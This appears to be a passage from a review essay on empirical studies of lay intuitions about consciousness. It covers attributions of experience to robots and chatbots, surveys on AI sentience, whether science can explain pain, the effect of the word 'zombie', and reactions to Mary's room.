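Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, thinks robots are the wrong subjects for these studies, because a question about whether a robot sees red may make sense only to people who already think robots can have experiences. When he asked people directly about beings that have experiences, he concluded that people do have a notion of felt qualities but take these qualities to be physical. The objection that he had taught participants the distinction still applies. But if his conclusion is right,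 ordinary people may have a concept of felt qualities, such as what pain is like, without the intuition that these qualities are non-physical.

### Robots that act like people

Jimmy is a very simple robot, so people might have denied that it feels pain just because it does so little. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, described imaginary robots of silicon and steel that are disposed to behave exactly like familiar living beings. Participants attributed sensations to the living beings but largely denied that the robots would have them.

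Huebner also described a robot that acts like a human. He varied both the body and the part that controls it, so some participants read about a human with a computer for a brain and others about a robot with a human brain. People were fairly confident that an artificial mind had beliefs but divided over whether it had feelings. When the robot had a computer for a brain, answers about its happiness did not differ significantly from an equal split between agreement, disagreement and neutrality. Of the 25 people who judged whether the human with a computer for a brain felt pain, 11 agreed, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. Scientific American simplifies these results when it reports that participants were willing to say that the robot believes triangles have three sides but not that it feels happy when it gets what it wants.

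Fiala, Arico and Nichols have a theory that could explain such divided answers. They think that a face, responsive behaviour or distinctive movement triggers a fast, automatic impression that something is an agent, which inclines people to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, including pain. Slower thinking can then override this inclination. The theory is hard to test with the Jimmy studies because participants had time to think. But in one study, Sytsma and Machery gave Jimmy a screen showing a face with changing expressions, and people still said that the robot saw the colour and felt no pain.

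### What people say about chatbots

A chatbot provides far stronger cues than Jimmy, because it can hold a conversation about almost anything, including its own feelings. In an early study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that a majority of people in the United States saw at least some possibility that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are phenomenally conscious. Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites this as one of several signs that the public is increasingly open to the idea. Comșa also cites a 2023 study in which most users attributed at least some degree of consciousness to the language model GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner.

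The answers about the vacuum cleaner suggest that people need little to grant "some degree" of consciousness. Other questions produce much lower figures. Anthis and colleagues found that about 20% of a representative sample of US adults thought sentient AI already existed. Ladak and Caviola found that people attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults, a nationally representative sample, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience existed at the time, or would exist by 2034 or by 2100. Respondents also estimated the chance that no AI system would ever have it. These are the median answers:

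| Group | In 2024 | By 2034 | By 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

A median of 5% is compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's majority, since anyone who answers 5% grants some possibility. The average was higher than the median in both groups, at 16% for the public and 12% for the researchers, because a minority gave much higher probabilities. So in 2024 most people thought AI systems probably had no experience, but not many ruled it out.

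Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that a being has subjective experience if there is a single viewpoint from which it experiences the world, and gave perceiving and feeling as examples. This made the question clearer than one about "consciousness", but it grouped seeing with feeling pain. Respondents who thought a chatbot with a camera could see but not suffer, as laypeople thought about Jimmy, had no way to say so. The figures therefore cannot show whether people group the two states as philosophers do.

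They are also from 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since then. Comșa may well be right that attitudes are shifting, but the studies asked about different systems in different words, so comparing their totals is a poor way to measure the shift. In *Behaviourism's Revenge*, Shevlin (2025) writes that users increasingly attribute mental states to AI systems, partly in play and partly in earnest.

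What chatbots say about themselves may also influence people. Comșa asked several systems whether they were conscious, and many, like Google's Gemini 3 Flash, said no. Developers usually train their systems to handle the question cautiously, so a user's doubt that a chatbot feels anything may partly reflect the developer's policy. In a University of York thesis, Syme found that appearance and content each contribute to the impression of a mind. Syme adapted a method in which a person speaks words that come from someone or something else, and found that language models could pass for human when their words came with a natural human appearance.

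### Can someone grant a chatbot experience without finding experience mysterious?

People can easily attribute experience to a robot or chatbot without being puzzled about how experience arises. For example, someone who thinks that pain is whatever makes a creature avoid damage and complain about it may decide that a sufficiently advanced chatbot has feelings, and see nothing left to explain.

People can also deny that a machine has feelings without finding consciousness puzzling. Participants who explained to Sytsma why a simple robot could not feel pain tended to say that it was metal, mechanical or non-biological. If anything, these answers suggest that they think pain depends on the right physical material, which is not evidence of a hard-problem intuition. Díaz, reviewing the research in 2021, knew of only one earlier study that had directly tested the central intuitions about whether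 experience can be explained or is physical, and it was not one of the robot studies.

Some of these results bear on one part of the hard problem, the apparent gap between what a system does and whether it feels anything. McLaughlin and Rose's participants largely thought that a robot could behave just like an animal and have no sensations. Dreksler and colleagues found something similar when they asked AI researchers whether AI systems could match humans at various kinds of work without subjective experience. There was no kind of work for which a majority of the researchers thought experience was necessary. Most of the public, however, thought an AI system would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books.

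But a hard-problem intuition requires more than separating experience from behaviour. If a robot and an animal behave alike, a person may still think that only the animal feels anything, and that the physical difference between neurons and silicon fully explains why. Dreksler and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience. The median answer was 60% in both groups, but the question did not specify what people would know about the system. It would be more useful to ask whether someone who knew every fact about a chatbot's hardware and software could still reasonably wonder whether it felt anything.

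## Do people think science can explain experience?

Díaz counted only one earlier study as a direct test, Gottlieb and Lombrozo's *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?* (2018), which was about the limits of science. Gottlieb and Lombrozo wondered why people object to a science of falling in love but not to a science of falling objects. In 1975, for example, a US senator gave the psychologist Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues a "Golden Fleece Award" for supposedly wasting public money on research into romantic love. Gottlieb and Lombrozo suspected that people think science cannot explain some parts of mental life.

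In the study, 317 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, were given a list of 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love, reaching for objects and using language. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that science "could one day fully explain" each one, and how uncomfortable that idea made them. Each participant then rated the whole list on one of several other scales, with about 50 people using each. One scale covered whether a phenomenon involves "a feeling of what it is like" that only the person having it can know, and another covered whether it is complex.

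Gottlieb and Lombrozo averaged the ratings for each phenomenon and compared the 46 averages. The more private and felt a phenomenon seemed, the less people thought science could fully explain it. The correlation was -.67, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. How complex a phenomenon seemed made almost no difference (-.06). People were also more doubtful about phenomena that seemed unique to humans (-.51) or under conscious control (-.39), and less doubtful about those that seemed to be a sign of something going wrong (.32). When Gottlieb and Lombrozo analysed all the scales together, the private, felt character of a phenomenon was the best predictor.

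### Is it the feeling or the privacy?

The scale that predicted doubt so well combined the idea that a state feels like something with the idea that nobody else can know about it. Only the first is central to the hard problem. Gottlieb and Lombrozo separated the two in a study with another 218 people. One group rated whether each phenomenon has a feeling associated with it. A second group rated whether an outsider could only guess that someone was experiencing it, which the researchers call privileged first-person access. A third rated whether a person can know about it through introspection.

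| What people rated | Correlation with "science could fully explain it" | Effect with the other two held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged first-person access | -.73 | -0.46 |
| Introspection | -.69 | -0.32 |
| Felt quality | -.64 | -0.07 (not significant) |

Gottlieb and Lombrozo found that felt quality predicted doubt about science on its own, but added almost nothing once they accounted for privacy and introspection. The three ratings had correlations above .70, so 46 phenomena are not many for telling them apart. Still, the result is a reason for caution about reading the first study as evidence of a hard-problem intuition. A person may doubt that science can explain love because no outside observer can access it. A perfectly reliable brain scanner would answer that doubt without closing the explanatory gap.

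The answers may also express values. Some people who said that science cannot explain love, for example, may have meant that scientists should not try to. Across the 46 phenomena, the more willing people were to say that science could explain something, the more comfortable they were with the idea (a correlation of .92). Gottlieb and Lombrozo leave open whether people believe that science can explain what they would like it to explain, or become comfortable with whatever they think it can explain. Gottlieb (2018) also found, in *Can we explain the human mind and experience?*, that people who see science as limited in explaining the mind tend to be more opposed to abortion, cloning and stem-cell research, whatever their religiosity or politics.

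### A low score can still be above the midpoint

Sytsma and Ozdemir pointed out that the average rating was above the neutral midpoint for the vast majority of phenomena, which means people mostly agreed that science could one day explain them.

This is compatible with a strong correlation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reaching for objects averaged 6.2 out of 7 and falling in love averaged 4.5. Falling in love seems far more private, so its lower rating fits the pattern that Gottlieb and Lombrozo found. But both averages are above the midpoint of 4. If the other 44 phenomena fell on a line between these two, the correlation would be perfect, and people would on average still think that science could explain every item on the list.

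The actual averages support the same conclusion. Gottlieb and Lombrozo later gave a longer list of 92 phenomena to another 317 people online and to 299 Berkeley undergraduates. The overall mean was 4.76 online and 4.83 among the students. Fischer and Sytsma report in *Zombie Intuitions* that only 7% of the online participants disagreed that science could explain having headaches, and only 8% disagreed that it could explain feeling temperature through touch. A headache is a very clear example of an experience, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people think science can't explain experience.

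These findings are weaker evidence against the idea that people sense a gap between brain activity and experience. Someone asked whether science could fully explain headaches may think of dehydration, blood vessels and stress, and reasonably say yes, though none of these causes explains why a headache hurts. The phrase "one day" also sets no time limit. People can be unable to imagine how brain activity produces pain and still trust future scientists to work it out. They would lack a problem intuition in the strict sense, since they don't think that explanation is impossible, but they might well share the puzzlement behind it.

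Sytsma and Ozdemir are right about how many people reject scientific explanations, but Gottlieb and Lombrozo's correlation shows that people do regard private experiences as harder for science to explain than other things. This fits Chalmers's fallback position, that problem intuitions have a widely shared basis, better than it fits the claim that most people have the intuitions.

### Is pain to the brain as water is to H2O?

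Díaz avoided some of these difficulties by asking about pain alone and naming a specific physical process. His participants read that neuroscientists have found activity in one brain area, the dorsal posterior insula, in every experience of pain. They also read that activity towards the back of this area makes a pain throb, while activity towards the front makes it stab. For a comparison borrowed from philosophers, they read about the chemical composition of water. They then rated, from 1 to 6, whether the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and whether the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. They answered matching questions about water and H2O.

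If people have problem intuitions, they should accept the statements about water more readily than the ones about pain. Díaz ran three studies with these statements, all on Mechanical Turk:

| What participants read | Participants | Agreed that brain activity fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The findings about pain and about water | 58 | 81% | 79% |
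| All, some or none of those findings | 64 | 81% | 77% |
| The findings about pain, and that their meaning is controversial | 60 | 47% | 57% |

In the first of these studies, the average rating for "fully explains" was 4.38 for both pain and water. The averages for "is just" were 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

But 4.38 out of 6 is only a moderate rating for water, which philosophers use as their model of a successful explanation. This may be partly because participants read in the story that water's freezing point depends on which isotope of oxygen it contains. The chemical formula is H2O whichever isotope is present, so a careful reader could deny that H2O fully explains water's properties. If that lowered the ratings for water, pain would look more like water than it should.

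Díaz worried that the findings about pain had pushed people into agreeing, so in the next study he gave one group the full stories, another only the first half of each, and a third no story at all. The amount of information made no significant difference, and large majorities still accepted both statements about pain. This time, people agreed more about water than about pain, a statistically significant difference. It looked larger in the groups that had read less, but each group had only about 21 people, too few to establish this. Díaz reports the difference but puts more weight on the majorities. Both matter, because a weak problem intuition would lead people to accept the reduction of pain, but a little less readily than the reduction of water.

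### What happens when the story mentions a controversy

For the third study, Díaz dropped the water case and rewrote the story to draw out any doubts. The new version described pain as subjective and brain activity as objective. It added that people had debated the relationship for centuries and that it "remains controversial" whether the two are the same thing or merely occur together. Agreement fell to about half.

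Díaz asked participants to explain their answers. He and two independent coders then sorted the explanations of the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity. They counted 15 people who thought pain could not be reduced to brain activity and 15 who thought the science was too weak or incomplete, including four who fell into both groups. One person in the second group wrote that understanding of the brain was "still at a very elementary level". So by this count, only a quarter of all 60 participants expressed a problem intuition.

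That count is rough, since the coders often disagreed with Díaz, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. He also looked only at people who denied that pain is identical to brain activity, although more people (53%) denied that brain activity fully explains pain. Fischer and Sytsma can't be relying on this study's ratings when they write that no problem intuition was shared by more than a quarter of participants in any of these studies.

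It is hard to say which version of the story better shows what people naturally think. The original told them that the location of brain activity "determines the qualitative character" of a pain, which comes close to saying that the explanatory gap is closed. The rewritten version told them that experts still disagree about this, which might reasonably make someone who knows nothing about the insula less sure. The group that read nothing avoids both problems, but it was very small.

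All the percentages are also imprecise. With 60 participants, a result of 47% is compatible with a true figure between about 34% and 60%, even if the sample is representative, and people who do paid tasks on a website may not be. The drop from 81% to 47% is too large to be explained by chance variation in small samples. However, Díaz changed several things in the story at once and did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions, so the results don't show which change mattered.

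### Do people distrust consciousness or the science?

In his last study, Díaz asked 119 people about four statements on pain. Two were the statements he had used before. The other two expressed the opposite view, that pain is different from the brain activity and that the activity cannot explain what pain feels like. He combined the answers into one score for problem intuitions, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.78, with 41% of participants above the midpoint, 48% below it and 11% exactly on it. This close split fits poorly with his conclusion that problem intuitions are not widespread.

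On average, participants agreed slightly both that activity in the insula fully explains the properties of pain (4.24) and that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain (4.33). People who accepted one statement tended to reject the other, but the correlation was moderate (-.445). A general habit of agreeing with statements may partly explain why both drew agreement. Another likely reason is that people took "the properties of pain" to cover its causes, location and intensity, and treated what pain feels like as something further. Díaz acknowledges that there may be better ways to ask about the kind of explanation that interests philosophers.

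Díaz then looked for the source of these intuitions. Participants rated whether the findings in the story were good science and whether science could discover much more about pain than the story mentioned. They also took a short test of reflection, with trick questions such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" Chalmers had suggested that problem intuitions might be especially common among reflective people in Western cultures. Other questions measured "inward thinking", which Díaz used as a sign of how well people know their own experience.

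Díaz entered all of these into a regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts the problem-intuition score when the others are held constant. People who thought the science was good had weaker problem intuitions (-.354), and so did people who thought it was complete (-.178). Reflection and inward thinking had no significant effect. Díaz concluded that problem intuitions come from doubts about the science and that they "do not tell" us anything about consciousness. In his view, this suggests there is no hard problem.

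The regression doesn't show whether doubts about the science lead to problem intuitions or the other way round. Someone who feels sure that pain is more than brain activity will probably be less convinced by a story in which scientists seem to have located it in the insula. Díaz anticipated this and checked whether inward thinking explained the link, but found that it did not. However, his questions about inward thinking asked, for instance, whether people find it useful to examine their feelings when solving personal problems. Someone who doesn't find this useful can still know what a toothache is like, so the result is little evidence about whether acquaintance with pain makes people doubt the science.

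The question about completeness has a different fault because it overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. If the activity described in the story does not fully explain pain, there is more to discover. Even a committed physicalist could say so, on the grounds that pain involves many parts of the brain. This is a good reason to think that some people who disagreed with Díaz's statements lacked a problem intuition, but it does not show that none of them had one.

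Ignorance of science is also a poor general explanation for these doubts. Gottlieb and Lombrozo's students had taken four psychology courses on average, and the number of courses was uncorrelated with how much they thought science could explain (-.02). If people doubted scientific explanations of the mind mainly because they didn't know the science, we would expect some relationship, although psychology courses may teach students about the field's limits as well as its successes.

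Even if Díaz had shown that ordinary people's intuitions come from doubts about neuroscience, he would have shown only that those intuitions are poor evidence for a hard problem. Philosophers who believe in one would still have their arguments. Ozdemir (2022) argues more carefully, in *Empirical Evidence Against Phenomenal Theses*, that philosophers usually defend the gap by appealing to intuitions they take to be natural and widespread, so the defence fails if most people don't share them. This objection is reasonable, but it works only if the intuitions are rare, and the near-even split in Díaz's last study makes that doubtful.

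### Consciousness and digestion

In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness*, Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025) asked laypeople the same questions about consciousness and about digestion, a bodily process that scientists understand well. If people resist physical accounts of the body in general, they should resist them for digestion too.

Participants rated statements about whether each process consists of something physical, whether physical processes are necessary and whether they are sufficient for it, and whether it interacts with the physical world. They generally gave physicalist answers about digestion. Their answers about consciousness were mixed, and the researchers conclude that physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes are both common.

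The four kinds of statement measure different beliefs. People who expect to stay conscious after death should deny that a brain is necessary. Property dualists, who think that physical beings have non-physical experiences, may accept that a brain is both necessary and, given the laws of nature, sufficient. They would object only to the idea that experience *consists* of something physical. Both physicalists and people who believe that an immaterial soul moves the body should agree that consciousness interacts with the physical world. A single overall score for physicalism would therefore hide these differences.

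Metzgar and colleagues also found that people with a stronger belief in an immortal soul gave more non-physicalist answers about consciousness. At least some of these answers may therefore come from religious teaching, although people might also believe in souls because consciousness already seems non-physical to them. Either way, belief in a soul is different from hard-problem intuitions, so the link makes it harder to treat the mixed answers as evidence of those intuitions. The ambiguity of the word "consciousness" also makes the answers harder to interpret.

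Metzgar and colleagues say nobody should take laypeople's beliefs about consciousness at face value. They study these beliefs because a theory of consciousness has to explain why people hold them. This use of survey results is more modest and safer than Díaz's.

### How much depends on the wording and the comparison?

Wording can account for much of the disagreement about how common the intuition is. Díaz's studies used the same website and the same two statements, but changing the story reduced the share choosing "fully explained" from four-fifths to slightly less than half. The first study alone would suggest that few people sense a gap, while the third alone might suggest that about half do. The phrase "could one day fully explain" makes agreement easier still, because people who disagree must rule out an explanation by any future science.

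Whether experience looks special depends largely on what it is compared with. Suppose someone rates science's ability to explain pain at 4.5 out of 7 and its ability to explain digestion at 6.5. She is optimistic about science if her pain rating is compared with the midpoint, as Sytsma and Ozdemir prefer, but she treats pain as an exception if it is compared with digestion. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the dispute over the midpoint comes from treating them as incompatible. Water is a riskier comparison than digestion, at least in the form Díaz used, because his participants were not very sure about water either.

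Neither factor explains why people given the same questions disagree. In the study that mentioned a controversy, some participants wrote that pain is more than brain activity, while others who read the same page accepted that it is only brain activity. Researchers could measure how much of the remaining variation is due to wording by randomly telling people that the question is settled, that it is controversial, or nothing, and then asking them all about pain, digestion and water in the same words.

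## How do untrained people respond to zombies and other thought experiments?

Questions about pain and digestion concern the world as people believe it to be. In a philosophical thought experiment, people have to imagine something that may never happen, so their answers depend even more on how the story is told. Fischer and Sytsma suspected that philosophical zombies seem conceivable to many people partly because philosophers call them "zombies", and they tested how much that word matters.

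### How one word could make the case seem conceivable

When people read the word "tomato", they think of red within about a quarter of a second. Psychologists call the typical features a word brings to mind its stereotype, and readers use them to fill in what a text leaves out. Writers rarely mention that a tomato is red, but they usually mention its color if it is green. If the text contradicts a typical feature, readers normally drop that feature within about a second.

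Fischer and Sytsma think this correction often fails when a word has several related meanings and one is far more familiar than the rest. When a text uses a less familiar meaning that shares only some features of the familiar one, readers have to keep the shared features in mind and suppress the others. But features that usually occur together activate one another in memory, so the shared features tend to bring back the ones readers are trying to suppress. Fischer and Sytsma call the result linguistic salience bias.

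"Zombie" seems to fit this description. Film zombies have rotting bodies, attack people and have little or no mental life. Philosophical zombies lack conscious experience but look and behave exactly like ordinary humans, so readers have to ignore the rotting and the attacks.

By definition, a philosophical zombie lacks experience, but people who hear that a creature has a body like ours and behaves like us normally infer that it is conscious. According to Fischer and Sytsma, the definition and this inference compete, and the film stereotype of zombies strengthens the idea that the creature has no experience. Some readers therefore accept that it is not conscious when they would otherwise have insisted that it must be.

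Sytsma had earlier questioned a similar explanation. Fischer and colleagues had studied the argument from illusion, which starts from the fact that things can look different from how they are and concludes that people are directly aware of something other than physical objects. In *Objectivity not salience bias?* (2019), Sytsma proposed another explanation of their findings, and *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019) defended the original one. Fischer, Sytsma and Paul Engelhardt later published an "adversarial collaboration", in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

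### What most people mean by "zombie"

To test whether "zombie" usually means the film monster, Fischer and Sytsma took 500 random sentences containing the word from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, and two coders sorted them by meaning. Of the sentences the coders could classify, about 81% were about the film monster, 15% were about someone listless or slow-witted, and only 0.3% used the philosophical meaning. Fischer and Sytsma also asked 50 people to each write ten sentences using the word, and about 82% of those sentences were about the film monster.

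They then asked 79 people to rate how typical various features are of zombies, on a scale from 1 to 7. Having a rotting body averaged 6.14, attacking humans 6.06 and singing 1.51. In a separate study, 91 people also rated a lack of conscious experience as typical. Another 213 people judged how plausible it was that various things are conscious. They found it implausible that zombies are, and generally rated them no higher than robots or geraniums.

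The stereotypical zombie isn't entirely mindless, however. People also thought zombies typically feel hungry (5.42), and it is hard to see how a creature could feel hungry without any experience. Fischer and Sytsma acknowledge this tension.

### "Zombie" against "duplicate"

Fischer and Sytsma tried the obvious test of the hypothesis, which is to ask people whether zombies are conceivable. Their 58 participants read about an exact physical duplicate of a person that behaves normally but "lacks conscious experiences". On average, they agreed slightly that it was conceivable that such duplicates might exist one day. But their answers were almost unrelated to whether they called the story contradictory (a correlation of -.04). Of the participants, 26% were neutral on both questions, and another 17% called the story both contradictory and conceivable.

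Fischer and Sytsma concluded that laypeople do not understand conceivability well enough to answer direct questions about it. The question may be part of the problem, since philosophers who think zombies are conceivable do not usually expect them to exist someday.

Fischer and Sytsma used an indirect test that Chalmers had proposed in 2002. In this test, people try to imagine a situation that fits a description, suppose that it is real and judge whether the description would then be true. In Fischer and Sytsma's version, participants read that future scientists scan a person and build an exact copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves in the same way as the person, but "all is dark inside". The text called the copy a "zombie" for half the participants and a "duplicate" for the other half. Participants then rated four statements about whether the copy would be conscious, and rated whether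 it would have various features of film zombies.

The researchers recruited participants by advertising a free personality test on Google. They accepted 638 native English speakers from North America with little or no training in philosophy, but more than 60% failed a check on whether they were paying attention or had understood the story. Among the 247 who remained, the average rating for the first three statements about consciousness was 5.02 out of 7 for the duplicate and 4.20 for the zombie. Those who failed also rated the zombie lower than the duplicate, so excluding them did not create the difference.

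To count as conceiving of a philosophical zombie, participants had to accept that the creature had a normal brain and behaved normally, and still deny that it was conscious. Fischer and Sytsma looked at the 188 people who accepted both points about the brain and behaviour. These are the percentages who disagreed with each statement about consciousness:

| Statement | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
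|---|---|---|
| It would be capable of having conscious experiences | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings and emotions | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings and sensations | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31.2% | 22.1% |

On the second and third statements, the word "zombie" roughly doubled the share of people who denied consciousness. The evidence on the first is weaker because the difference was statistically significant only when tested for an effect in the predicted direction. The difference on the fourth was not significant. Fischer and Sytsma suspect that many participants did not understand the fourth statement, which is close to the philosophers' phrase "what it is like". In one of their preliminary studies, 55% of people gave a neutral answer to a similar statement. Answers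 to the other three statements were closely related, which is modest evidence that laypeople see feelings, sensations and conscious experience as belonging together.

Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies, and that most laypeople cannot conceive of them when the story uses a neutral word. The second conclusion is much bolder. Even taken at face value, the figures show only that most people did not *deny* that the duplicate was conscious, a group that includes everyone who chose the neutral answer.

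### What were the participants imagining?

The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's "Zombie Intuitions"* collected commentaries from four philosophers. Chalmers was unsurprised by the effect of the word "zombie". Philosophers define zombies as lacking consciousness, so he thinks calling a creature a zombie is like calling it a "non-conscious duplicate", whereas "duplicate" leaves open whether it is conscious. By his count, the zombie version of the story contained about five indications that the creature was not conscious, and the duplicate version contained one. He also points out that philosophers made the same argument for years under other names. Ned Block wrote about "absent qualia" and Keith Campbell about an "imitation man", and Chalmers does not think these versions were notably less effective.

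Fischer and Sytsma's data suggest that the word "zombie" kept some of its film stereotype. People who read about a zombie were more inclined to agree that it would have a rotting body and attack and eat humans, even though the story said it would be just like the original person. They would have no reason to expect this if "zombie" were only shorthand for "non-conscious duplicate". This effect was small, though, and Chalmers may still be right that most of the larger effect on consciousness came from people treating the word as information that the duplicate was not conscious. His remark about older labels is only an impression of how philosophers reacted, so it does not show how laypeople would respond to "imitation man".

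Liu (2021), in *All is Dark Inside*, objects to Fischer and Sytsma's use of the phrase in her title. Chalmers uses the phrase in his book after stating plainly that a zombie has no conscious experience, so his readers know what the darkness stands for. Fischer and Sytsma's participants read it without that explanation. They could have taken "dark" to mean gloomy, sinister or mysterious, or ignored the sentence because it made no sense to them. They would then have been judging an ordinary physical copy of a person, which nearly everyone would expect to be conscious.

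Fischer and Sytsma had good reason to use the metaphor, because participants who were told outright that the duplicate had no experience might have denied that it was conscious just by repeating what they had read. But their own data support Liu. In one preliminary study, people found it fairly plausible that beings that are alive but "dark inside" are conscious. Fischer and Sytsma even suggest that some readers of the duplicate story resolved the conflict by imagining a creature full of dark thoughts and feelings. Those readers pictured someone miserable rather than trying and failing to imagine a zombie.

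Fischer and Sytsma doubt that plainer wording would have helped. They cite a study in which Peressini asked undergraduates whether a medical procedure could remove their inner experience without affecting their brain or behaviour, and whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them who had no inner experience. Only 8% thought the first possible, and 12% the second. Liu replies that the students may have been thinking about what could happen given the laws of nature, whereas the zombie argument is about what is possible in a much wider sense. Asking about a medical procedure encourages the narrower reading. Liu suggests telling participants that there is something strange about the duplicate's mind, as if "the lights are on but nobody is home", though she admits that people also use this idiom to call someone stupid.

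Frankish has a different worry, about the word "duplicate". The zombie argument requires a "bare" duplicate, which copies a person's physical properties and nothing else. Participants may instead have imagined a "rich" duplicate, which also has whatever the laws of nature normally produce from those properties. He compares imagining a zombie to imagining an exact copy of fire that does not burn, which requires imagining different laws of nature. The word "duplicate" may therefore bias answers in the opposite direction from "zombie", by leading people to imagine that consciousness is present.

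The story probably made this worse, because Fischer and Sytsma set it in the future of the real world. They did so because Chalmers's test tells people to treat the imagined situation as real. Chalmers expects any real duplicate of himself to be conscious, so he would probably agree with the statements in the table. Fischer and Sytsma would then count him among those who cannot conceive of zombies. The 15% to 20% are therefore better read as the share of people who deny the duplicate's consciousness without much prompting than as the share who *could* conceive of a zombie.

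### Does this discredit the zombie argument?

The effect of the word "zombie" alone does little to weaken the argument, because, as Liu notes, philosophers can state it without using the word. The effect does weaken evidence that depends on the word, including people's first reactions to stories about zombies. In the 2014 survey of professional philosophers, about 60% said that zombies were conceivable, but the question used the term. Fischer and Sytsma cite unpublished research that found salience bias among philosophers, and infer that it affected these answers too. Their inference is reasonable, but philosophers have usually read the definition many times, and only an experiment that tested them with both "zombie" and the alternative term could show how much the label influences them.

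In their summary for The Brains Blog, Fischer and Sytsma explain that a framing effect alone doesn't show which answers to discard. The salience-bias account is meant to settle this by identifying "zombie" as the faulty wording, which leaves the answers about duplicates as the ones to trust. But if Frankish is right, both words are faulty and bias people's answers in opposite directions.

Fischer and Sytsma's stronger argument relies on the small number of people who denied that the duplicate was conscious. They accept that a few bright people can be right when most are wrong, so they checked whether the minority was better educated or had more training in science or psychology, and found no sign of this. They therefore treat the two groups as equally well placed to judge, and conclude that the majority's answer makes the minority's nearly worthless as evidence.

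Participants may not have understood the same question, and most had little reason to think for long. If they had done both, this would be a fair way to weigh their answers. Chalmers's test also requires people to endorse their judgment on reflection, and philosophers to then look for anything that might undermine it, whereas participants read one paragraph and rated some statements. The results are a reason to distrust quick reactions to zombies, but they barely change the case for or against zombies being conceivable on reflection.

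Fischer and Sytsma take up a broader concern from Edouard Machery, who contributed the commentary "How to Kill the Undeads?". In a 2017 book, Machery pointed out that many philosophical thought experiments separate things that usually go together. Zombies are an extreme case, since everyone who has ever met a being with a normal human body and behaviour has taken it to be conscious. Habits of inference that work well in daily life may be poor guides to such a case, whatever it is called. This could count against people who find zombies inconceivable as much as against those who find them conceivable.

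Frankish, a physicalist who welcomes the result, thinks that even clear answers would reveal little about the nature of consciousness. If everyone agreed that a bare physical duplicate of a person would not be conscious, this would show that people think of consciousness as non-physical, but people have often been wrong about the things they have concepts of. Such agreement would, however, matter a great deal for the meta-problem.

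Fischer and Sytsma believe they have weakened the hard problem itself, because philosophers use the conceivability of zombies to argue that experience is non-physical and that science cannot explain it. But people need not reach the puzzle through that argument, since someone can wonder why brain activity hurts without ever having imagined a zombie. Chalmers predicted in 2018 that judgments about conceivability would be less common than judgments about what Mary learns, so a low figure for zombies is roughly what he should expect.

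### What happens when Mary sees a rose?

Mary's story avoids some of these difficulties, because readers don't have to imagine different laws of nature. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, Berent (2023) gave the story to English-speaking adults in five small online experiments. Participants rated how transformative it was for Mary to see a red rose after a life in a black-and-white room. In the first four experiments, they also rated how likely the experience was to "show up" in a scan of her brain.

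Berent compared Mary with several other characters, including Jack, a brilliant billiards player who learns the laws that govern the balls from a crash course in physics, and Susan, a painter of red roses who learns the science of colour. In other experiments, Mary either saw the rose clearly or saw it flash by too quickly to notice.

| Comparison | Participants analysed | More transformative | More likely to show up in the brain |
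|---|---|---|---|
| Mary sees red; Jack learns physics | 25 | Seeing red | Seeing red |
| Mary sees red; Susan learns colour science | 57 | Seeing red | Seeing red |
| Mary sees the rose clearly; she sees it without noticing | 29, then 56 | Seeing it clearly | Seeing it clearly |
| Mary and Jack; two AI systems that gain matching abilities | 28 | Mary seeing red | Not asked |

In every experiment, people rated Mary's first sight of red as transformative. The differences were large, and on the transformative scale, for example, the ratings for Mary and Susan were more than two standard deviations apart. The samples were small, but the results support Chalmers's expectation that people would react strongly to Mary.

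Berent thinks the reaction comes from two biases. The first is intuitive dualism, which she regards as innate and a matter of degree. In her account, knowledge and beliefs seem especially separate from the body, while seeing seems closely tied to it because people see with their eyes. The second is essentialism, the belief that a thing has an inner nature that makes it what it is, so that a raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon. Berent cites evidence that people who think this way also locate a person's essence in the body.

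Together, the two biases would make seeing red seem more transformative than learning physics. Seeing seems to happen in Mary's body, so it can affect her essence, while knowledge seems too detached from the body to affect it. On this account, people are impressed by Mary's experience because it seems *physical*. On what Berent calls the ontological account, they are impressed because they sense that the experience is non-physical.

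Berent looked for a link with dualism by asking 56 of her participants which mental traits would appear in an exact replica of someone's body and which would survive in an afterlife. They thought traits involving knowledge and belief were less likely than other traits to appear in the replica but more likely to survive death. People who expected the other traits, such as sensations, to appear in the replica tended to rate Mary's experience as more transformative (a correlation of .32).

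This link is modest. The corresponding correlations with beliefs about the afterlife were .16. With so few people, the difference between .32 and .16 could easily be due to chance. Participants' ratings of what would show up in the brain also rose with their belief that traits survive death, which Berent's theory does not predict. She suggests some people gave high ratings to everything. When she allowed for this statistically, the brain ratings were still related to beliefs about the replica. However, none of the experiments measured essentialism directly, and Berent accepts that she hasn't shown that either bias causes the reaction.

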